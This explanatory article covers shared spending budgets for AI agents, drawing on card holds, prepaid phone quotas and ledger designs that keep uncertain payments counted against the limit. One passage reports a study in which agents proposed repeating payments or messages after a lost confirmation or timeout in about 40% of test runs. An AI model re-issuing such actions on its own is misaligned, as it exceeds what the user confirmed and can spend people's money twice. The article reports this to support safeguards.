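The static figures come from 5,190 calls. The mean is far above the median because some calls had reservations far larger than their cost. Neither figure measures exactly how much money other agents lose access to, since a very cheap call can have a high ratio and still tie up little. A more useful measure is the share of reserved money that agents spend. Khan puts it at 25.5% for the static method and 47.5% for the adaptive one, so the adaptive method would let nearly twice as many calls run at the same time.

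Direct counting would add 19–35% to the time of a 5-second model call, compared with 3.2% for a ledger on another continent. It also can't predict the length of the answer, so its advantage should shrink when answer lengths vary a lot.

Discounts widen the gap further. Khan notes that Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has cached from an earlier request. Unless the discount is certain, the program has to reserve the full price.

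Whether a large reservation costs anything depends on how the operator pays. In Khan's example, 1,000 agent sessions a day average 50 cents each, for a total of $500, but the static method reserves about $3,000. An operator with a prepaid account may have to deposit the $3,000 in advance. If the provider bills afterwards, the reservation is only an entry in the operator's ledger and does no harm until it blocks another call.

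### Forty tasks on a five-cent budget

Khan also tested the static method in Rig, the Rust framework for AI agents, with a single agent, 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05. The library served 22 tasks and refused 18. The agent spent $0.0404, and no call cost more than its reservation.

The agent stopped after 22 tasks because the remaining budget was slightly less than the average reservation. The tasks cost about 0.18 cents each, and the average reservation was 5.64 times the cost, or about 1.04 cents. When the refusals began, 0.96 cents remained. The formula for the tickets also gives 22 tasks if every task costs the average amount.

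Khan projects that all 40 tasks would have cost $0.073, so most of the refusals were correct. But at the average price, the budget could have covered 27 tasks, which suggests that about five refusals were unnecessary. This is an estimate from one run, and Khan calculated both the reservations and the costs from text length rather than from actual bills.

The program could recover most of the unused money by using the quick estimate while the budget is large and counting tokens directly once a static reservation no longer fits. With reservations of 1.1 times the cost, the formula gives 27 tasks, and only the calls near the end would wait for a token count.

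### Hidden reasoning and the upper bound

The library's reservation is an upper bound only if the provider never bills for more output than the request permits. Reasoning models can break this condition because they produce intermediate text before they answer, and providers charge for it even when they hide it. Khan reports 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones.

Suppose a program reserves 1.5 cents for an answer of up to 1,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens. If the model also produces 50,000 hidden tokens, they add 75 cents to the bill. Twenty such calls would cost over $15, but the program would have reserved only 30 cents for them.

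According to Khan, the usual output limit doesn't cover hidden reasoning on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Providers can define their limits differently and change them, so an operator should check the documentation for the exact model and setting. The operator can also test the limit by setting it low, asking a hard question, and comparing the billed output with it. If the limit does include hidden tokens, it caps the billed output, but the model may reach it before answering, and the operator still pays for the call.

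Khan recommends the provider's own reasoning controls as the main protection. Some set a general level of effort, which gives the ledger no amount to reserve. Others set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, whose price the program can add to the reservation. A maximum of 1,024 tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents. (Khan gives 15,360 budget units, which at $0.00001 each would be 15 cents. The mistake is on the safe side, but it would cause many false refusals.)

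Reserving even a correct maximum can tie up a lot of money because the model often uses much less. On tasks with extended reasoning, Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost. At 40 times, a 5-cent call requires a $2 reservation, so a $5 budget allows only two such calls at once.

### What large card holds do to customers

Fuel stations have long reserved for the worst case. The pump stops at the authorized amount, so the hold on the customer's card has to cover the largest likely fill-up. Visa and Mastercard raised the maximum hold from $125 to $175 as fuel prices rose in April 2022, according to *Who's Responsible for Debit Card Holds?* (Lenard, 2022), an article from a fuel retailers' trade association.

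A hold this large can tie up most of the money in a small account. KHOU, a Texas television station, reported that a customer who bought $32 of fuel found a $125 hold that nearly emptied her account. The hold was about four times the price, close to the ratio implied by Khan's 25.5% figure. It disappeared after 24 hours, but until then she couldn't have spent the money on food or medicine.

The customer may also have to pay a fee. A reader told ABC News that she had $68.61 in her account when a station placed a $75 hold, and her bank charged her for insufficient funds. The Federal Reserve (2009) proposed banning overdraft fees that a customer would not have incurred if the hold had matched the actual purchase.

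In summer 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, interviewed 36 people with low or moderate incomes, individually or in focus groups. Its report, *Consumer experiences with overdraft programs*, says that some blamed negative balances on fuel and rental-car holds that took too long to disappear. Many objected to overdraft fees of about $35. The CFPB chose people who had experience of overdrafts and warns that they don't represent all customers, so the interviews confirm that the harm occurs but can't be used to estimate how often.

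Hotel and rental-car holds can be even larger. Lenard puts them at $500 or more and says few of these businesses now accept debit cards at check-in. A $500 hold would block the whole travel budget even if the final bill were $200.

Merchants that can increase a card hold later don't need to reserve for the worst case. Visa warns car parks, electric-vehicle chargers and online grocers that overestimates may cause declined purchases. An agent can likewise reserve the expected cost if it can pause and request more before exceeding it. If it can't pause, it should reserve the maximum. An agent that pauses may still have to leave its task half finished if other agents have taken the rest of the budget.

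An agent can also remove the uncertainty before the purchase. Cash App's *Paying at Gas Stations* tells cardholders to avoid the hold by prepaying for a chosen amount of fuel at the register. For an agent booking a flight, the equivalent is a fare that the airline guarantees long enough to complete the booking.

### Quota sizes on shared phone accounts

In prepaid phone services, smaller quotas leave more credit free for other sessions but require more messages between the network and the account.

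To study the choice, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2006), in *Credit Allocation for UMTS Prepaid Service*, simulated one prepaid account with several simultaneous sessions. Each data packet costs one credit, and after each packet the session has a 95% chance of continuing, so an average session needs about 20 credits. The chance that a first grant of *k* credits lasts the whole session is

1 − 0.95^(*k* + 1).

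The table applies this formula to an account with 60 credits. The third column follows from the same model if the account doesn't run out.

| Credits per grant | Chance that one grant is enough | Average grants per session | Sessions that can start at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 4.2 | 12 |
| 10 | 43% | 2.4 | 6 |
| 20 | 66% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 40 | 88% | 1.1 | 1 |

In the simulations, fewer sessions started and fewer finished when grants were larger. Lin and colleagues tested two remedies. The first halves the grant when the full amount isn't available, so if a grant of 40 credits leaves only 20, a second session can start on those 20. The second takes unused credit back from a running session and divides it between that session and the new one. Grant size mattered less with the second remedy.

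The simulations didn't show that larger grants save messages, though the table suggests they should. Lin and colleagues divided all credit requests, including those from refused sessions, by the number of sessions admitted. Large grants caused so many refusals that this average went up.

A family sharing one data allowance is a closer match for a group of agents. Huang, Su and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Reservation Scheme in Online Charging System for Family Shared Plan*, point out that large reservations can make the allowance look exhausted when it isn't. An earlier version, *A Dynamic Reservation Scheme based on Online Charging System*, notes that some family members may lose service as a result.

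Their method sets each quota by multiplying the expected length of a session by its expected data rate. For a new session, it uses the phone's activity at the same time of day over the past 30 days. For later quotas, it uses the rate over a recent period, such as the last half hour. If the family's predicted use exceeds the remaining allowance, the method reduces the new quota in proportion. For example, if one phone is likely to need 60 MB and the others 40 MB, but only 60 MB remains, the first phone gets 36 MB.

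In simulations, this required at least 22% fewer messages than a fixed quota. But Huang and colleagues invented the usage patterns, and no real families took part.

A group of agents could use the same approach for model calls, reserving enough for 20 calls at a time while the budget is large and for one or two near the end.

### Admitting a call while any money remains

The Go package on pkg.go.dev uses a looser rule, which admits a purchase while any money remains, even if the new reservation doesn't fit.

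With $240 reservations, this rule at first admits three of the five travel agents instead of two. If the tickets cost $150 each, the group spends $450, as intended. But once those charges settle, the remaining $50 lets a fourth agent pass, which brings the total to $600. If the first three tickets had cost $240 each, the group would have spent $720.

As long as no charge exceeds its reservation, the excess is always less than one reservation, because the total was below the limit before the last purchase and that purchase can add no more than it reserved. The $720 example contradicts the stronger claim in the package's documentation that the limit can't be exceeded if every estimate is an upper bound.

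For small calls, the excess this rule allows can be worth accepting. A group with 25-cent reservations will exceed a $500 budget by less than 25 cents, if at all. At the average price, the agent on Khan's five-cent budget could have completed 28 tasks instead of 22, going over by about a seventh of a cent. An operator that can't accept any excess could lower the limit by one reservation, but this is nearly identical to the strict test and brings back its refusals.

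The bound fails if the reservations are too low. If five agents reserve $40 each but each ticket costs $150, all five pass the budget check and the group spends $750. That is $250 over budget, which is more than the $200 they reserved in total.

### Reserving less because few calls are expensive

An operator can also reserve less than each call's maximum cost, expecting few calls to reach it. Airlines use similar reasoning when they sell more seats than a plane has.

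Suppose nine calls in ten cost 10 cents and the tenth costs $1, for an average of 19 cents. The budget is $20, and all the calls start before any of them settles. If the program reserves 40 cents per call, it admits 50 calls. They cost at least $5 in total, and each expensive call adds 90 cents, so the budget can cover up to 16 expensive calls. If the costs are independent, the chance of 17 or more, which would exceed the budget, is about 1 in 260,000.

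The table compares this with a case where the costs rise together. In that case, nine batches in ten contain only cheap calls, and the tenth contains only expensive ones. Each call still costs 19 cents on average.

| Reserved per call | Calls at once | Chance of overspending, independent costs | Chance of overspending, costs rise together | Excess when all are expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 20 | None | None | None |
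| $0.40 | 50 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 10 | $30 |
| $0.25 | 80 | 2.7% | 1 in 10 | $60 |
| $0.20 | 100 | 30% | 1 in 10 | $80 |

If the costs of calls are independent, a 40-cent reservation looks almost as safe as a $1 reservation and admits two and a half times as many calls. If the costs rise together, the group overspends by $30 in one batch out of ten. Even if such a batch occurred only once in a thousand, overspending would be about 260 times as likely as it would be with independent costs.

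Agents' costs often rise together. Agents that run the same model on the same web page all pay more if the page gets longer. Khan's catalogue includes a case in which a single image, encoded as text, made a request 31 times too long for the model. If 50 agents load the same image, all 50 calls may be expensive. Fares can also rise at once for all the agents booking travel to the same conference.

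Records of individual calls can hide this risk, since the average cost and the share of expensive calls are the same in both cases. Operators should also compare the total costs of batches. They can start with a few calls and reserve more for the rest if the first charges are high, but this doesn't help if costs rise after most calls have started.

A safer approach is to decide how much overspending is acceptable, add it to the budget, and divide the total by the maximum cost of a call. With a $20 budget, $10 of acceptable overspending and a $1 maximum, this allows 30 calls at once. That is 20 fewer than with 40-cent reservations, but the batch can't exceed the budget by more than $10, even if every call costs the maximum.

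## When an unused reservation can safely be released

Suppose an agent reserves $200 from the travel budget, sends a payment to an airline, and crashes before any reply arrives. If the ledger keeps the reservation forever and the airline never received the payment, no agent can ever spend that $200. If the ledger releases the money after a time limit, another agent may spend it before the airline's charge comes in.

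### A late payment can spend the same money twice

Zhu and Wang demonstrate the second fault with a budget of two units, each enough for one purchase. In the travel example, the budget would be $400, enough for two $200 tickets. Agents A and B start with one unit each.

| Event | Units free in the ledger | Purchases completed |
|---|---|---|
| B spends its own unit | 1 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit and sends a payment, but the reply is lost | 0 | 1 |
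| The program in charge stops waiting and refunds A's unit | 1 | 1 |
| B receives the refunded unit and spends it | 0 | 2 |
| A's payment completes after all | 0 | 3 |

The agents have made three purchases with a budget for two because of a mistaken refund. An atomic debit doesn't prevent this, since the ledger approved each purchase only when a unit was free.

A longer time limit makes the fault rarer but can't rule it out. When the limit expires, either A's request got lost on the way, or it went through and only the reply is late. The refund is safe only in the first case, but the program in charge can't distinguish the two, because in both it sent a request and received no reply. Waiting another hour would resolve this only if someone guaranteed that no payment could take longer than that.

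The same applies to the 60-second reservations in Cycles. If an agent crashes just after paying, nothing extends its reservation, and the money returns to the budget whether or not the airline has sold a ticket.

### Uncertain money stays charged

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to release money only on proof that the purchase did not happen and cannot happen later. Until then, it still counts against the budget. Their ledger puts every unit in exactly one of six places:

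| Place | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available (*A*) | An agent may spend it |
| In transit (*T*) | It is moving from one agent's share to another's, and neither can spend it |
| Reserved (*R*) | An agent has set it aside, and the payment has not left |
| Quarantined (*Q*) | The payment may have left, and the outcome is unknown |
| Committed (*C*) | A confirmed purchase used it |
| Forfeited (*F*) | The operator has given up on learning the outcome, and nobody may spend it again |

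Together, the six amounts always equal the budget originally issued, *B*:

*A* + *T* + *R* + *Q* + *C* + *F* = *B*

If the travel agents have bought one $200 ticket and are waiting for confirmation of another, the ledger shows $100 available, $200 quarantined and $200 committed, for a total of $500. They cannot buy a third ticket until the second payment is resolved.

This equation covers only the ledger's own records. A second rule connects those records to real purchases by requiring that every purchase have its own ledger entry and that confirmed charges plus the maximum cost of all uncertain purchases not exceed *B*.

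Separate entries for reserved and quarantined money make it easier to recover from a crash. The ledger first records the reservation, then moves the money to quarantine and permits the payment to leave. The program sends the payment only after this second step. If the program crashes between the two steps, the money is still listed as reserved, which means nothing was sent, so the program can release it immediately. If the program crashes after the second step, the money stays in quarantine, even if the crash came just before sending. Sending first would be worse, because a payment could leave while the ledger still listed it as unsent.

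A quarantined reservation can end in three ways. A receipt for a successful purchase commits the actual price and returns the rest of the reservation. A certificate that the purchase did not and cannot take effect returns the whole amount. Without either, an operator can forfeit the money, which then stays unavailable even if evidence turns up later.

### Generation numbers for lost agents

Sometimes a company wants to give a lost agent's share to a replacement, but the old agent may only have been slow and could still try to spend the same money. Zhu and Wang therefore number each generation of ownership. Before the replacement can spend anything, the controller registers the new number with the payment gateway, which then rejects new requests that carry the old number.

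A new generation number doesn't cancel a request that the gateway accepted earlier, so the number alone doesn't prove that the money is free. Suppose the lost agent had $300, of which $200 is quarantined and $100 was never touched. The ledger has to resolve or forfeit the $200 payment before it can pass the $100 to a new generation. Under this strict rule, an operator in a hurry may have to write off the $200 to free the $100.

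### Four conditions and how Zhu and Wang tested the design

Zhu and Wang show that the real spending limit depends on four conditions. For each condition, they describe how a single unit can be overspent, or its cost missed, when only that condition is absent.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each unit has one owner | Two agents reserve the same unit for different purchases, and both go through |
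| Each operation produces at most one purchase | A seller makes two purchases from one request, and the ledger records one |
| The receipt states the complete charge | The seller charges one unit, the receipt reports zero, and the ledger frees the unit |
| The gateway blocks the old owner before the unit is reissued | It accepts an old request after the new owner has the unit, and both purchases go through |

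Zhu and Wang then used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a small version of a system can reach. With two units and two actors, the checker found 16,592 distinct states and no violations. A smaller model of budgets passing between agents had 21 states and also no violations. When they added a refund after a timeout, the checker found an unsafe release four levels into its search.

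They also built a prototype with the ledger and the gateway in separate processes, and killed processes nine times at critical points, such as just before and just after the ledger saved a reservation. Spending stayed within the limit in all ten test cases. When they put the timeout refund back, an independent checking program caught it.

These tests are good evidence that the rules work as intended, and the timeout result is convincing because the fault appeared so quickly. But the models were tiny, and the prototype ran on one machine without transfers between separate ledgers. Zhu and Wang also wrote the gateway themselves.

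The gateway is the hardest part to obtain in practice, because their proofs assume that it:

- handles every payment, with no other route to the seller
- treats repeated copies of a request as one, and rejects a changed request that reuses an old identifier
- rejects new requests from earlier generations
- keeps each charge within the reserved maximum
- can report truthfully, at any later time, whether a purchase happened and what it cost

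If a seller provides receipts but can't block late requests, the ledger can still protect the limit by continuing to charge the budget for any amount whose status is uncertain, possibly forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger's arithmetic is still correct, but nobody can be sure that its totals match the bills.

### What an idempotency key does and doesn't prevent

Many payment services provide part of this through idempotency keys, which work like the request keys in Cycles but apply to the purchase itself. If the same key arrives twice, the service returns the first result instead of charging again.

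But the key identifies a request, not the money behind it. In the trace with two units, A's payment and B's second payment have different keys, so the service correctly treats them as two purchases. Keys also don't carry over between sellers. If an agent gets no reply from one airline and books with another, each airline sees a new request.

An agent can accidentally defeat the protection if it restarts the task and creates a new key. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents try to repeat an action when its outcome is unclear. They tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, in 10,152 runs.

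| What the agent experienced | Runs in which it proposed an equivalent action again |
|---|---|
| The confirmation was lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the program restarted | 24% |
| All runs | 39.8% |

The table shows that an operator can't rely on the model to leave an uncertain payment alone. It doesn't measure how often agents repeat payments in normal use, because every run included one of these problems.

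### Retry, charge the maximum, or cancel

Three designs from 2026 agree with Zhu and Wang that silence is not proof, but they do different things about it.

| Design | What it does when the reply is missing | What the seller or service must support |
|---|---|---|
| CapLease | Resends the same request with the same key | Idempotency keys |
| Agent libOS | Charges the reserved maximum and doesn't resend automatically | Nothing further, though a way to look up the result helps |
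| AID-Guard | Checks the result, then releases the money only if the service has permanently blocked the first request | Idempotency keys, lookup and a binding cancellation |

Xu and colleagues designed CapLease, which keeps a durable record of each action that a user has confirmed and how many times the agent may carry it out. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record instead of a new permission. Just before the action, CapLease atomically changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" and gives it a fixed idempotency key. After a crash, the program resends the request with that key until it can mark the record "committed".

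In the tests, this stopped all 4,036 repeat attempts from becoming second purchases, while ordinary single-use tokens stopped none, because the agent received a new token each time. Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted processes in 12,000 test runs. No actions were duplicated when the receiving service honoured the key, but duplicates appeared when they tested a service that didn't. The checks took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

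CapLease has to recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same thing. It missed 0.9% of equivalent pairs with rules written for each tool, and 13.9% without them. A more important limitation for a shared budget is that a user can revoke an action only before it is prepared. After that, CapLease finishes the purchase and has no procedure for abandoning it and releasing the money. This is a problem if the company no longer wants the purchase, for example because another agent has already found a cheaper ticket.

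*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents. The system reserves the maximum an operation could use and releases the reservation only if it can certify that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum and leaves the operation marked as unknown. A linked task can then stop and wait for a person.

This closes the reservation without any help from the seller, at the price of some lost budget. If the agent reserved $250 and the airline never received the payment, the ledger counts $250 as spent when the true figure is zero. (The example is a translation, because Agent libOS budgets cover model calls, tokens, data and computing time, and not money.)

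Zhang's recovery test crashed a task at six points. Each time, the system sent the external request at most once and left unclear outcomes for an operator. In a larger test with 100,000 records, it worked through all 1,000 unfinished ones. Agent libOS also passed all 33 of its safety tasks, but most of these concerned permissions and data access. None of the tests measured how much budget the maximum charges waste, which would depend on how often replies go missing and how far reservations exceed actual costs.

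*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) is the only one of the three that can recover reserved money after a request has reached an outside service. It first queries the service for the result. If the purchase went through, it records the charge. If not, the service has to cancel the request in a way that also blocks any late copy. AID-Guard can then either release the reservation or transfer it to one replacement request, but not both.

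Tong and colleagues tried this with Stripe, a payment company whose interface can cancel a pending payment. Using Stripe's test mode, they found:

- In 210 trials of ordinary payments, retries and conflicting requests, every outcome was the one they had specified beforehand.
- In 30 recoveries, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and completed one replacement.
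- In 30 races, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment. The cancellation won every time, and no payment went through.
- In 10 crash tests, the program stopped after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before recording this. After restarting, it checked with Stripe before allowing a replacement.

Another 10 trials with Resend, an email service, also produced no duplicates. This protection lasts only 24 hours because that is how long Resend keeps idempotency keys.

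These results are the most useful for an operator because they come from real companies' interfaces, but the sample is small and no money moved. In the races between a payment and its cancellation, the payment never won narrowly, which is the case where a mistake would be most expensive. Other trials covered successful payments, but without a competing cancellation.

AID-Guard is slow, though Tong and colleagues had not optimised it. A normal operation took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without it, and proving that a request had no effect took 14.5 seconds on average. That wait is acceptable for safely releasing the money reserved for a $200 ticket, but far too long for a model call that costs a cent. In its strictest form, AID-Guard also lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. This was mainly because each action had to match a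 pre-approved list exactly, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of the recovery rules.

### Why card networks can let a hold lapse

Card networks must work with millions of merchants, most of which can't issue proof that a payment will never happen, so the networks let holds expire and decide afterwards who pays for a late charge.

Suppose an airline places a $200 hold on a company's card and has ten days to submit the charge. It submits nothing in that time, so the hold lapses and another agent spends the $200. On day 12 the airline's charge arrives. The same money has paid for two purchases, as in Zhu and Wang's trace.

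The difference is that the airline has broken a rule. TD warns merchants that a transaction completed after the deadline may be disputed and charged back, which means that the bank takes the money back from the merchant. In Visa's *Late Presentment, Condition 12.1*, the advice to a merchant that really did miss the deadline is to accept the dispute. (The condition number is out of date, and Visa's *merchants dispute management guidelines* now list late charges under condition 11.3.)

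Unlike an ordinary timeout, the deadline shifts the loss from a late charge to the merchant. A late charge can still go through, but the merchant has a reason to submit on time and is also the party best able to prevent the delay.

This protection is incomplete for the company. The budget is overspent from the day the charge arrives until the dispute succeeds, and someone has to notice the charge and dispute it. If an employee has already taken the flight, the company may still owe the airline the fare. A charge that arrives on day 9 is valid even if the company's own ledger released the money after 60 seconds.

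### What a time limit costs

An operator that can't get proof from a seller can still choose a sensible time limit. Suppose a company's agents lose the reply to two $20 purchases a day, or 60 a month, and half of those purchases went through. Assume the charges take one to ten days to appear on the card, except for one that takes longer.

| Rule | Money tied up at the end of the month | Charges that arrive after the money was released |
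|---|---|---|
| Never release without proof | At least $600, growing by $600 a month | $0 |
| Release after ten days | $200–$400 | $20 |
| Release after 60 seconds | A few cents | $600 |

The ten-day rule avoids nearly all late charges and keeps the stranded money from growing. A late charge causes overspending only if agents have already used the released money, which they probably will have if the shared budget is busy. The ledger should record a late charge even if it breaks the limit, since rejecting it would only hide the loss.

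The ten days suit this company because its charges normally appear within that time. For a model provider that reports usage within minutes, an hour might be enough. A company can measure the delay from its own bills by comparing the time of each purchase with the time its charge appeared.

A company can also create some of the missing proof by giving each purchase its own card number. Before releasing the money, it closes the number, after which the issuer should decline any new request. It then checks that no hold or charge is already outstanding. This works much like Zhu and Wang's generation numbers, with the card issuer as the gateway, and the airline doesn't have to change anything. The company would still have to accept a small risk, because card networks allow a few kinds of charge without prior approval.
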